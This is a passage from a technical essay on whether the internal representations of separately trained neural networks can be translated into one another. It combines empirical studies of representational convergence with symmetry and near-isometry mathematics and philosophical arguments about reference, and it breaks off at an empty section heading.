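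Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in overlap is at least partly a change of scale, because the ten nearest items lie closer in a larger set and matching them requires finer agreement. This is true, but it doesn't establish fine-grained convergence between pictures and text. Koepke and colleagues make the same point, and they found that pairs of networks with the same kind of input kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets. Shi and colleagues' own measurements show a similar contrast. When they enlarged a set of captioned photographs 64-fold, which lowers chance overlap 64-fold, the typical overlap between vision and language networks fell about 11-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell a little over twofold between two vision networks, and hardly at all between copies of one language model with different starting points. A precise translation is therefore much more plausible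 between two networks of the same kind than between a vision network and a language model.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and agreement between vision and language networks stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. CKA was then 83–92% of its level between two vision networks, but RSA, which depends on the whole ordering of distances, was only 51–58% of its level. They conclude that the two kinds of network share coarse structure and arrange the details differently. This seems slightly too simple, because RSA computed separately within each kind of object was 77–85% of the level between vision networks, so vision and language networks also agree to some extent on details such as which dogs of one breed look alike.

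The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones, and measured ability on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The recent models did not follow the old trend, and extending the original line predicted their agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on two older measures that are closer to plain text prediction. Among a million items, better language models showed no greater agreement with vision models when the researchers counted each item's ten nearest neighbours, but they did when the researchers counted the nearest hundredth of the items.

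Another problem is that one picture can have many good captions. When the researchers added up to 11 captions for each picture, or up to 12 pictures for each caption, the overlap fell. They treat this mostly as a flaw in the score, but it also matters for translation, because a one-to-one map between pictures and sentences may not exist.

### Neighbourhoods and exact distances

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction for width and depth to the original experiment, with 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correction mattered because the widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of items to eight times that number. It lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on distances, and named this the Aristotelian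 hypothesis after Plato's student. They see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours.

Shi and colleagues dispute the negative finding about global convergence. They show that the chance level of CKA for a pair of layers is √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and P_X and P_Y are the effective numbers of dimensions the two layers use, which can be much smaller than their widths. When the reported score is the best over all layers, the correction depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that produced that score. In the LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance and prepared the data as in the original experiment, the correction did not change the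 direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested. Global convergence is therefore an open question.

These trends are fragile. In the BLOOMZ family, leaving out a step that clips extreme values changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Two of the four families contain only three sizes of network. It is well established that vision and language networks agree more than chance would predict, but much less clear how the agreement grows with size. For translation, the amount of agreement matters more than how it changes with size.

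Separately trained networks agree only modestly on exact distances. You and colleagues weighted each neighbour that two networks share by how well the networks agree on its distance, after rescaling. On one setting, a 10% mismatch reduces the weight to about 0.39. The 204 pairs kept 39% of their original score on average on this setting, and 6% on a setting ten times stricter. Mismatches averaging between 15% and 20% would produce roughly these figures. These mismatches are large, because an item's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours typically differ in distance by only a few per cent. Even if a unique best translation exists, errors of this size could make it hard to recover from the distances.

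You and colleagues also argue that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They compared minimum spanning trees (the shortest set of links that connects all the items) and found that all 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance. But a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links two networks shared. Most of this evidence is therefore still about local neighbourhoods.

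Vision and language networks differ in which pairs of items are further apart. Shi and colleagues checked this by fitting one network's distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that keeps the order. The curve explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy. The mismatches therefore don't arise just because each network stretches all distances in its own consistent way, as the two objectives in the idealised world do, and a translation method that uses only the order of distances will meet much the same difficulty.

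### Agreement about individual concepts

An average over many items can hide one misplaced concept, even when two networks perform equally well. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives a clear example.

Its experiments trained the same image classifier several times with two-dimensional representations, and the runs reached similar accuracy with different layouts. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. A translation that maps trucks to trucks exists, since both networks recognise them, but matching clusters by position could easily pair trucks with the wrong class. This problem may be smaller in large models, because two dimensions leave little room to arrange the clusters, and the same work found that wider networks were more alike on artificial data.

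Training history can leave lasting differences too. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on pairs of small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits through different sequences of training. The networks ended with nearly the same accuracy but different representations, and further training did not remove the difference. Both results show that equal performance is weak evidence of equal representations, but neither contradicts the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts convergence for large networks with many tasks.

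### Shared training data

Large models resemble one another partly because their training data overlaps. GPT, Llama and PaLM were all trained on Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, and on Wikipedia. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, measured this effect by training pairs of small networks and varying the share of training examples they had in common. Similarity tended to rise with the overlap in image classifiers, image generators and small language models.

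They also varied the task while keeping the data fixed. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit, so one network could learn to name the shape and another to name the digit from the same pictures. Networks with more similar tasks had more similar representations, and sharing both data and tasks had the strongest effect. So some of the measured convergence probably arises because people who build models choose similar data and tasks, and not only because of the structure of the world.

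Networks can also converge without sharing any training examples. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, invented pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but different words and low-level rules. They trained one network on each language, so the two networks had no sentence in common, and then compared their responses to sentences and their translations. The middle layers had similar neighbourhoods, and the similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels of grammar. This is good evidence that common structure alone can produce similar geometry. However, the researchers built that structure into the languages, and how much structure real pictures and texts have in common is disputed.

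The same work distinguishes similar geometry from shared coordinates. When one network learns two languages, a sentence and its translation can have similar neighbours but lie in quite different directions. A simple readout trained on one language then fails on the other. The network came to use the same directions for both only if its training included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. These sentences served the purpose of a dictionary, because the map between the two sets of coordinates can still be missing when the neighbourhoods are similar.

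Nobody has fully separated the two causes in large models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that completely independent training data is unattainable at that scale. It reports that untrained networks with the same architecture show almost no similarity, which rules out architecture as the whole explanation but leaves shared data as a possible one. The cause hardly matters for translating between two existing models, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether a translation will exist for a system with very different experience, such as an agent that has moved from classical physics to quantum physics. Two models trained on Wikipedia are not a good test of such a prediction because they share training data.

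### What the networks might be converging on

Some critics accept that networks align but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that it is unclear what the networks are supposed to converge to. The idealised argument treats reality as a probability distribution over events, but a distribution is not itself a representation, so representations could not become identical to it. This seems a fair criticism of the wording. A defender can answer that networks converge on one way of encoding the distribution, the dot products in the formula above, but that answer depends on all the formula's assumptions.

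*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a more fundamental objection, about whether a translation is correct. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem. If something in a mind responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, correlations alone don't determine whether it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse or cow on a dark night" and is always right. The measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis are all correlational.

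Suppose one network has a concept of diamonds and another has a concept of things that look like diamonds on camera. If every diamond-like picture in the test set shows a real diamond, the two concepts can have the same neighbours and the same distances to everything else. A translation would then match them with a perfect score, but an agent that used it to pursue diamonds could accept glass that looks like diamonds on camera.

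## Symmetry and the number of equally good translations

The networks in these experiments match only partly. If two systems matched completely, some pairing of their concepts would preserve every relation. Other pairings might too, and the number of such pairings depends only on the symmetries of either system alone.

### Counting perfect translations

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) gives the usual definition of complete agreement. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. If the relation is distance, it must preserve every distance, which makes it an isometry.

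Newman's example is a group of people and a sheet of paper with one dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. In one of his groups, four people form a ring. Ada knows Bill, Bill knows Cleo, Cleo knows Dan, Dan knows Ada, and no other pair know each other (the names are not Newman's). The drawing is a square. If someone erases the names, Ada can go on any of the four dots. Bill can then go on either of the two dots joined to hers, which fixes the places of Cleo and Dan. There are therefore 4 × 2 = 8 ways to put the names back so that the lines still join the people who know each other.

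A self-symmetry, or automorphism, is a rearrangement of a system's members that leaves all its relations unchanged. Moving everybody one place round the ring is a self-symmetry, and so is leaving everybody in place. The ring has eight self-symmetries, and there are also eight ways to name the dots. In general, if there is an isomorphism from system A to system B, the number of isomorphisms from A to B equals the number of self-symmetries of A.

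To prove this, let f be one isomorphism from A to B and g any other. Follow g from A to B, and then follow f backwards to A. Both steps preserve every relation, so the round trip is a self-symmetry of A. Call it s. Then

g = f ∘ s, where s = f⁻¹ ∘ g

which means that g is f preceded by s. Conversely, take any self-symmetry s of A and follow it with f. The result preserves every relation, so it is an isomorphism. Two different self-symmetries send at least one concept to different places, and f keeps those places distinct, so different self-symmetries give different isomorphisms.

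One can therefore tell whether a perfect translation would be unique by examining A alone, before anyone has built B. Ana's four colours had four perfect translations because they formed a rectangle, which has four symmetries.

An even simpler case is four points on a line, with P at 0, Q at 1, R at 5 and S at 6. Reversing the line, which sends position x to 6 − x, swaps P with S and Q with R. This preserves every distance, because PQ and RS are both 1, PR and QS are both 5, and the pairs PS and QR each map to themselves. Apart from leaving everything in place, this is the only self-symmetry. P and S are the only points 6 apart, so they must either stay in place or swap, and Q must then go to whichever point is 1 away from P's new position. This system therefore has exactly two perfect translations into a copy of itself. The points at 0, 1, 4 and 6 in the earlier example have only one, though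 they look nearly as symmetrical.

The orbit of a concept is the set of concepts that self-symmetries can map it to, including itself. Here the orbits are {P, S} and {Q, R}, while all four of Ana's colours form a single orbit. The size of a concept's orbit is the number of partners it can have across all perfect translations, so a concept alone in its orbit always has the same partner. P and Q each have two possible partners, but these choices aren't independent, because P moves to its mirror image only if Q does too. The concept of an end point, which covers both P and S, translates unambiguously.

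### Symmetric regions

Reversing the line moves all four points, but a self-symmetry can also leave most points in place. Suppose a system has five points, with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0) on a horizontal line and (3, 1) and (3, −1) on either side of it. Reflecting the points across that line swaps the last two and leaves the other three where they are. No other rearrangement preserves the distances, so there are two perfect translations, and they agree on three of the five points. Any two concepts can be swapped in this way if every other concept is equally far from both.

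A region can also be symmetric on its own but not as part of the whole. The four points at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on the line are symmetric by themselves, but adding a fifth point at 8 breaks the symmetry. The new point is 8 away from P and only 2 away from S, so swapping P and S no longer preserves the distances, and the translation is unique. A researcher who matches only a cluster of concepts from a large model may therefore find an ambiguity that matching the whole model would remove.

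Separate symmetric regions multiply the number of translations. A system of 1,000 concepts that contains ten unrelated pairs of interchangeable ones, and no other symmetry, has 2^10 = 1,024 perfect translations, even though 980 of its concepts have only one possible partner. The total number of translations is therefore a poor guide to how much of a system is ambiguous. The ambiguity of a particular concept depends on its orbit, the set of concepts that the system's symmetries can map it to.

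### Left and right on the human body

Researchers in computer graphics face this problem when they match body shapes, for example when they pair each point on a model of a standing person with the same point on a model of that person crouching. Bending a knee changes straight-line distances a lot but barely changes distances along the skin, so the researchers look for a pairing that preserves distances along the skin. Ovsjanikov, Mérigot and colleagues (2013) point out in *Shape Matching via Quotient Spaces* that at least two pairings are then equally good, because the body is nearly its own mirror image. One pairs the left hand with the left hand, and the other pairs it with the right. Methods that use only these distances typically return one pairing without indicating that another exists, and common benchmarks accept either.

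Describing each point in more detail doesn't help if the details come from the same geometry. One popular description records how heat would spread over the skin from a given point. On a perfectly symmetric body, heat would spread from the left thumb exactly as it does from the right. Any description computed entirely from a system's internal relations is likewise identical for all members of an orbit, because a self-symmetry preserves everything that goes into the computation.

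An earlier method by Ovsjanikov, Ben-Chen and colleagues, in *Functional Maps*, produced a blend of the direct and mirrored maps when given only descriptions of this kind for two models of a horse. With some extra constraints, it produced a map that preserved distances well and exchanged left with right. Subtracting this map from the blend recovered the direct map.

The 2013 method translates each point into an orbit instead of a single point, so the left thumb becomes "one of the thumbs". This translation between orbits is unique. Every perfect translation also gives the same result for any quantity that is equal at mirrored points, such as the distance from the tip of the nose, because two perfect translations differ only by a self-symmetry, which leaves the quantity unchanged. The same is true of a utility function that gives interchangeable states equal utility. Matching orbits was also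 easier than matching points. On a collection of models of people and animals, the method did about as well as the earlier one, without any hand-matched or automatically matched landmarks, and ran about five times faster.

When converting a map between orbits into a map between points, choosing left or right separately for each point can make the map jump from one side of the body to the other between neighbouring patches of skin. Ovsjanikov and colleagues avoided this by dividing each body into two halves and matching whole halves, which gives two coherent maps. For a pair of octopus models, one map between orbits yielded eight maps between points. But the distances don't determine which half of a body is the left one.

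Human bodies also have a nearly symmetric region. *MapTree* (2020) describes maps that match a person's legs correctly but swap left and right in the upper body. Such a map is smooth and good enough that a search for the best map can get stuck on it, but it is an imperfect translation because the left hand is closer to the left foot than the right hand is.

### Inverted colours

The inverted spectrum is the best-known philosophical argument of this kind. It assumes that what people say and do about colours reveals only how each person's colour experiences relate to one another. It also assumes that two people's experiences could differ even if all these relations were the same. If both assumptions are true, nothing the two people said or did could reveal the difference.

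Suppose that Ana and Ben have the same set of colour experiences, but Ben experiences Ana's green when he looks at tomatoes. This difference is undetectable only if colour space has a symmetry that exchanges red and green. Whether it has one is an empirical question, and the lightness of vivid yellows already rules out some exchanges. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer examined the possibilities in 1999 and concluded that reversing the whole rainbow would be detectable, but that three other rearrangements might not be, depending on whether certain colour categories count among the relations that have to be preserved.

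Palmer also described a more general limit on what behaviour can reveal, which he called the isomorphism constraint. Behaviour can establish how experiences are related, but it can't distinguish two sets of experiences whose relations are the same. This limit doesn't depend on symmetry, because Ben's experiences might be unlike any of Ana's and still be related to one another in the same way. If colour space had no self-symmetry, there would be exactly one perfect translation, and it would pair Ana's red with whatever Ben experiences when he sees a tomato, but the two experiences might still feel quite different. A unique translation identifies the concept that plays the same role in the other system, and it takes a further argument to show that the two concepts are alike in any other respect.

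Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, rejects the second premise, arguing that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with the same relations, so the case isn't logically possible. Other replies accept the limit but argue that more relations matter than Palmer allowed. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) argues that the nature of a colour experience depends partly on relations outside colour space. Red's connections with blood, heat and ripe fruit might break a symmetry among the colours themselves, as the fifth point at 8 did. *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999) objects that Palmer's imagined colour machine is far too simple to match human colour experience.

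Adding relations can reduce the number of self-symmetries but never increase it, because a self-symmetry has to preserve every relation. The added relations make an exchange of red and green much less plausible than it looks on a colour wheel. This argument doesn't answer someone who believes that experiences have a character beyond all their relations, and in that case Harrison's objection is the relevant one.

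### What if the relations can change too?

So far the relations have stayed fixed. Ana and Ben measure their sheets with the same ruler, and a translation has to match a distance of 3 on one sheet with a distance of 3 on the other. Other famous arguments also let the relations vary, and then symmetry no longer limits the number of translations.

The points at 0, 1, 4 and 6 have no symmetry, so only one of the 24 possible pairings with a copy of themselves is a perfect translation. But for any pairing, we can define a new "distance" between two points in the copy as the ordinary distance between their partners in the original, and the pairing preserves this distance by definition. All 24 translations are therefore perfect if the relation may be chosen after the pairing.

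Newman used this fact against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that people know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure. Newman took this to mean that people know only that some relation with a certain structure holds among the parts of the world. But some relation with that structure holds among the members of any collection of the right size. On Russell's view, people would therefore know only how many things the unperceived world contains.

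One can reply that the relation must be real, not a list of pairs made up for the purpose. Newman answered with four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that joins a to each of the others. This relation can be written as an arbitrary list of pairs, but it is also the real relation of having names from different alphabets. Newman thought it was hopeless to require an important relation instead, because if all one knows about two relations is which things they join, one has no basis for calling either more important. He concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as being close together in space and time. Philosophers usually read Russell's reply, a letter of April 1928, as a concession, but Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter.

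Newman's objection doesn't apply to comparisons between neural networks as long as researchers use the same distance formula for both networks. But it does apply if the translation method can warp one network's space without limit, because such a method can make any pairing of a finite set of points fit exactly.

W. V. Quine's argument about translating an unknown language also depends on reinterpretation. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage in a rabbit's life", since these are present whenever a rabbit is. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one would help only if the linguist already knew which expression meant "the same". A rival translator can render that expression as "part of the same rabbit" and still fit all the evidence. Quine later generalised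 the idea with proxy functions, which assign each object a proxy, such as the whole universe except for that object. If each predicate is reinterpreted to apply to the proxies of the things it used to apply to, every sentence keeps its truth value. This doesn't require any symmetry among the objects, because the predicates change along with them.

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument applies the same method to one's own language. If "Bolt" and "Gatlin" exchange referents, "Bolt is faster than Gatlin" becomes false. If "faster than" is also reinterpreted so that it holds between Gatlin and Bolt, in that order, the sentence is true again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains the argument with these two sprinters and a third, varying both what the names refer to and how the runners are classified. Putnam claimed that one can reinterpret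 a whole language this way and keep the same sentences true in every possible world. For example, in worlds with cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" could refer to cherries and "mat" to trees.

Symmetry is an obstacle to Putnam's argument, because a rearrangement that is a self-symmetry leaves the relations unchanged and so gives the predicates the same interpretation as before. Identity is the extreme case, since no rearrangement changes the fact that everything is identical to itself and to nothing else. Barr's *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* (1997) reports that Ed Keenan found the theorem to be false for finite models, in which identity is definable. Barr proved it for infinite models, with a harder argument than Putnam's. Button's *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* defends Putnam as largely immune to mathematical objections, and the main dispute is philosophical.

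Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the most influential reply. As Lewis reconstructs the argument, any interpretation of our words that makes our whole theory of the world true is correct, and almost any consistent theory has such an interpretation in almost any world. An ideal theory could therefore hardly be false, which Lewis finds incredible. He replies that a correct interpretation must do more than make the theory true. It must also, as far as possible, assign words to natural classes, such as pieces of gold, whose members resemble one another in a way that arbitrarily listed objects do not. Naturalness comes in degrees, so on Lewis's view the correct interpretation is the one that best balances naturalness and truth.

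Putnam's objection to any such proposal was that a rule about reference is just more theory, and one can reinterpret its words like any others. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to obey the rule itself, not just make a sentence about the rule come out true. This seems right, since a thief can't comply with a law against theft by redefining "theft". But Lewis's answer depends on there being objective similarities in the world, which Newman's opponent could not assume while claiming to know only structure. Yudell (2010) argues that some recent attempts to rescue views like Russell's also need natural properties.

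Natural classes can rule out "cherries in some worlds and cats in others". They help less with Quine's rabbit, since Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Williams (2005) considers the proposal well motivated but severely limited. Naturalness also can't distinguish between the members of an orbit, because once the natural relations are fixed, the counting theorem applies again and each self-symmetry of those relations gives an equally natural translation. Lewis's reply therefore works against arbitrary relations but would leave P and S, at the two ends of their line, as interchangeable as before.

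### Random graphs and real concepts

Small examples make symmetry look more common than it is in large systems. *Asymmetric Graphs* (Erdös and Rényi, 1963) studies random graphs, in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is linked. Every graph with two to five points has a self-symmetry other than leaving every point in place, while some graphs with six points have none. As the number of points grows, the probability that a random graph has such a self-symmetry approaches zero.

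Exchanging two points leaves the graph unchanged only if each of the other n − 2 points is linked either to both or to neither. Each point meets this condition with probability 1/2, so all of them do with probability 1/2^(n − 2). A random graph with 30 points has 435 pairs, and the chance that any of them is interchangeable is below one in 600,000. There are more rearrangements that move more than two points, but each requires more links to match. Erdös and Rényi proved that the probability that any of them leaves the graph unchanged also approaches zero as n grows.

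The translation is also easy to find. Babai, Erdős and Selkow (1980), in *Random Graph Isomorphism*, showed that a simple procedure can test whether almost any graph perfectly matches another, in time proportional to the size of the input. The procedure identifies the best-connected points by their number of links, which is different for each, and then identifies the remaining points by which of these they are linked to.

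These results hold only for finite graphs. If a coin toss decides whether to connect each pair of points in an infinite sequence, the resulting graph has self-symmetries with probability 1. *The Random Graph* (2013) describes how two people who do this independently will almost certainly produce graphs with the same structure. There are then infinitely many perfect translations between the two graphs.

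Real concept systems are finite, but their concepts aren't related at random. Many concepts belong to hierarchies, which look more like trees (graphs without loops) than like random graphs. Almost all large trees do have self-symmetries, because somewhere in the tree two end points are attached to the same point. For example, if a model represents two beetles only as members of the same genus, they are interchangeable.

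Sparse relations can also leave several translations equally good. Erdös and Rényi's result for graphs with a fixed number of links requires somewhat more than (n/2) log n links. For 1,000 concepts that is about 3,450 links, so each concept has about seven on average. With far fewer, several concepts will probably have no links, and any two of those can be swapped without changing the graph. Rare concepts, about which a model has learned little, are therefore the most likely to be ambiguous.

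Most concepts have many kinds of relations, though, and some of these usually break the symmetry. Left and right are nearly interchangeable in geometry, but most people are right-handed and have their hearts on the left. A large model of the world is unlikely to have a self-symmetry that rearranges most of its concepts. It is much more likely to have a few interchangeable pairs, or small interchangeable regions like the left and right sides of an object.

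A few facts may be all that breaks such a symmetry. Erdös and Rényi measured a graph's asymmetry by the smallest number of links one must add or delete to create a self-symmetry. For a graph with n nodes, this number is never more than (n − 1)/2, and for most large graphs it is close to n/2. In a random system of 1,000 concepts, one would have to change about 500 of the 499,500 possible links, or 0.1%, to make some pair of concepts interchangeable. But 500 is also about half of the relations that one concept has with the others, so a few scattered errors would not be enough. A real pair such as left and right could be far closer to interchangeable than any pair in a random graph. Small changes can also remove symmetry. Goldreich (2025) shows that every graph is close to one with no self-symmetry, measured by the share of all possible links that differ.

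Exact symmetry is even rarer when the relations are measured distances. With three or more concepts, a self-symmetry needs at least two distances to be exactly equal, and distances measured in a trained network almost never are. By the counting theorem, nearly every perfect translation between networks would then be unique, but the reason can be trivial. For example, if the last of the points at 0, 1, 5 and 6 is moved to 6.01, all six distances are different and only one translation is perfect, but reversing the order of the points changes no distance by more than 0.01.

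## Near-isometries and the margin that uniqueness needs

A translation that is unique only because of a difference of 0.01 is no help to anyone whose measurements are off by that much. Two real systems never match exactly, so in practice the best translation is a near-isometry, a one-to-one map with small distortion. The distortion of a map f from A to B is the largest change it causes in any distance:

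dis(f) = maximum over pairs x, y of |d_B(f(x), f(y)) − d_A(x, y)|

Whether a near-isometry is the only good one depends on near-symmetries, which are rearrangements of a system's own concepts that change every distance only a little.

### Out by one map and back by another

Suppose that f and g are one-to-one maps from A to B, each with distortion at most e. As in the proof for perfect translations, follow g from A to B and then f backwards to A, and call the round trip s. For any two concepts x and y, the trip out along g changes their distance by at most e. The trip back along f changes it by at most e again, because f takes s(x) to g(x) and s(y) to g(y). Therefore

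|d_A(s(x), s(y)) − d_A(x, y)| ≤ 2e

and s is a rearrangement of A with distortion at most 2e. If f and g disagree about any concept, s moves that concept.

Let the margin of A, written m, be the smallest distortion of any rearrangement of A other than the identity. If e is less than m/2, at most one map from A to B has distortion e or less. If there were two, going to B by one and back by the other would rearrange A with distortion below m, which contradicts the definition of m. The lemma doesn't guarantee that such a map exists.

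The points at 0, 1, 4 and 6 have a margin of 1. Their six distances are different whole numbers, so any rearrangement changes some distance by at least 1. Exchanging the points at 0 and 1 changes no distance by more than 1, and neither does reversing the order of all four. For any other system, at most one map into it has distortion below 0.5.

The guarantee fails when the distortion is exactly 0.5. For example, the other system could have points at 0, 1.5, 4.5 and 6 on a line. Matching the points in order changes the distances 1, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2 to 1.5, 4.5, 6, 3, 4.5 and 1.5, so the distortion is 0.5. The other system is its own mirror image, so matching the points in reverse order gives the same six distances and therefore the same distortion.

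For any finite A, we can build such a system by averaging each distance with its value after the rearrangement with distortion m. The averages still obey the triangle inequality, so they are the distances of a possible system, and two different maps into it have distortion m/2. For the exchange of 0 and 1, the averages can be distances along roads, though not straight-line distances on a flat sheet. A road runs from S past R, 2 km away, to a fork 3 km further on, and P and Q lie half a kilometre down the two branches. Either P or Q can stand for the point at 0, with the other standing for the point at 1, and the distortion is 0.5 both ways.

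The same argument bounds the gap in distortion between the best matching and the second best. If the best map has distortion e, every other map has distortion at least m − e, since the round trip's distortion is at most the sum of the two. Applying the near-symmetry and then the best map gives another map with distortion at most m + e. The gap is therefore between m − 2e and m. A distortion of 0.1 is reassuring if the margin is 1, because every other map has a distortion of at least 0.9. The points at 0, 1, 5 and 6.01 have a margin of only 0.01, so if the best map has distortion 0.1, another has distortion at most 0.11.

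Exact symmetries divide a system into orbits, but near-symmetries do not, because their distortions can add up. For example, among 101 points at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100, swapping the points at 0 and 1 has distortion 1, and so does swapping the points at 1 and 2. But no rearrangement with distortion 1 sends 0 to 2, because it would have to send 100 to a point at least 99 away from 2, and no point is that far away.

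### Why margins are small

By the triangle inequality, swapping two concepts changes any distance by at most the distance between those two. The margin is therefore at most the smallest distance between any two concepts in the system, so a single pair of near-synonyms is enough to make it tiny.

The margin of a whole system is therefore a pessimistic guide to most of its concepts. Each concept can instead have its own margin, the smallest distortion of any rearrangement that moves that concept. The same proof shows that all maps with distortion below half of this margin agree on where the concept goes. For the points at 0, 1, 10 and 30, the first two can trade places with distortion 1, but any rearrangement that moves 10 or 30 changes some distance by at least 8. All maps with distortion below 4 therefore translate 10 and 30 the same way, although they may disagree about 0 and 1.

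The margin can also be far smaller than the smallest distance. An example adapted from a thin rectangle in Väisälä's *A survey of nearisometries* (2001) has five points: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.1), (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Exchanging the last two preserves their distances to (0, 0) and (1, 0), and changes their distances to (0, 0.1) only between 1 and about 1.02. The distortion is therefore about 0.02, although the exchanged points are 0.2 apart and no two points are closer than 0.1. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving a point slightly sideways barely changes its distance to a faraway point. Near-isometries are thus especially likely to differ on distinctions along directions in which the representation varies little.

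A single bad measurement can make the largest change in any distance large, so most matching methods use the root-mean-square change over all pairs instead. The lemma also holds for this measure, with the margin measured the same way, but the margin shrinks as the number of concepts grows. Exchanging two of n concepts affects only 2(n − 2) of the n(n − 1)/2 distances. If the closest two concepts are a distance δ apart, the root-mean-square margin is at most about 2δ/√n. With 1,000 concepts, the lemma guarantees uniqueness only if the root-mean-square change is below about 3% of δ.

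Both versions of the lemma cover the worst case, in which every error favours the wrong matching. Independent random errors rarely all favour it, so a correct matching can often survive much more noise than the lemma permits.

### Ten clusters of five

Concepts often come in groups, such as breeds of dog or kinds of truck. Suppose a system has ten clusters of five concepts each. Concepts in the same cluster are at most 0.1 apart, and concepts in different clusters are at least 5 apart. Suppose also that the clusters are easy to tell apart, in the sense that if we pick one concept from each, any rearrangement of the ten changes some distance between them by at least 2.

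Shuffling the concepts within each cluster moves each concept by at most 0.1, so no distance changes by more than 0.2. The five concepts in a cluster can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, so the ten clusters allow 120^10, or about 6 × 10^20, combinations. If the right translation into another system has a distortion of 0.1, each of these combinations gives a matching with a distortion of at most 0.3. A matching picked at random translates only about ten of the 50 concepts correctly.

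The translation of clusters tolerates much more distortion than the translation of individual concepts. A rearrangement that breaks up a cluster must stretch some distance from at most 0.1 to at least 5, and one that moves whole clusters changes some distance by at least 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. So any two maps with distortion below 0.9 send each cluster to the same place. The lemma guarantees the same for individual concepts only when distortion is below a threshold of at most 0.05. With distortion between 0.05 and 0.9, a researcher can be certain which cluster is "trucks" and still be unable to tell which of its five members is "fire engine".

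### Near a rigid motion

A famous theorem seems at first to promise more. In 1945 Donald Hyers and Stanislaw Ulam considered maps of an entire space, such as the infinite plane, that preserve every distance to within ε. They proved that if such a map f reaches every point and leaves the origin in place, it stays close to a rigid motion U, which preserves distances exactly. The theorem covers any Hilbert space, meaning a space with ordinary straight-line distances and any number of dimensions, even infinitely many. According to Šemrl (2025), in *Approximate isometries of Hilbert spaces*, the original bound was

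‖f(x) − U(x)‖ ≤ 10ε for every x

and it took until 1995 to find the best possible bound, 2ε.

The proof finds U by zooming out. To find U(x), double x again and again, apply f, and shrink the result by the same factor:

U(x) = limit of f(2^k x)/2^k as k grows

An error of ε matters less and less at larger scales, so in the limit no error is left.

A map can be close to a rigid motion and still send individual points to the wrong places. Väisälä's survey includes an example on the line by S. J. Dilworth. Let f shift every point left by ε, except that 0 stays at 0 and ε goes to −ε. A plain shift would send 0 to −ε and ε to 0, so f swaps the destinations of these two points. It preserves every distance to within ε and stays within ε of the shift everywhere. Dilworth used this map to show that the bound 2ε can't be improved when the rigid motion must fix the origin. As a translation between concepts,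 f gets exactly two points wrong, and a bound like the one in the theorem can't rule out that error.

A second gap is that the theorem doesn't determine which rigid motion to use. Each near-isometry is close to some rigid motion, but two near-isometries may be close to different ones. Ana's four colours, for example, fit Ben's dots after either a rotation or a reflection.

The theorem also relies on infinite space, since one can't keep doubling a concept's position in a finite set. For maps of a ball in d dimensions, Väisälä gives a bound of 10d^(3/2) times ε. In 100 dimensions the factor is 10,000, so for a ball of radius 1 the bound is useful only if ε is well below 0.0001. Eva Matoušková showed that no bound works for every dimension. She constructed maps that change all distances by an arbitrarily small percentage, yet for any rigid motion, they send some point of the ball at least 0.7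 away from where that motion would put it. Her construction twists pairs of coordinates into slow spirals, and for changes of up to 10% it uses more than 10^14 dimensions, so it doesn't model an actual network.

If the second space has more dimensions than the first, the error can be larger even without such exotic maps. Šemrl proved that the component of f(x) in the image of the rigid motion U is still within 2ε of U(x), but his bound on the perpendicular component is √(6ε‖x‖ + ε²). For ε = 0.01 and a point at distance 1 from the origin, this is about 0.25. The true worst case may be somewhat smaller, though one of Šemrl's examples reaches 0.14. Small errors in distance can therefore accompany much larger errors in position, again because of Pythagoras's theorem.

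### The Gromov-Wasserstein distance

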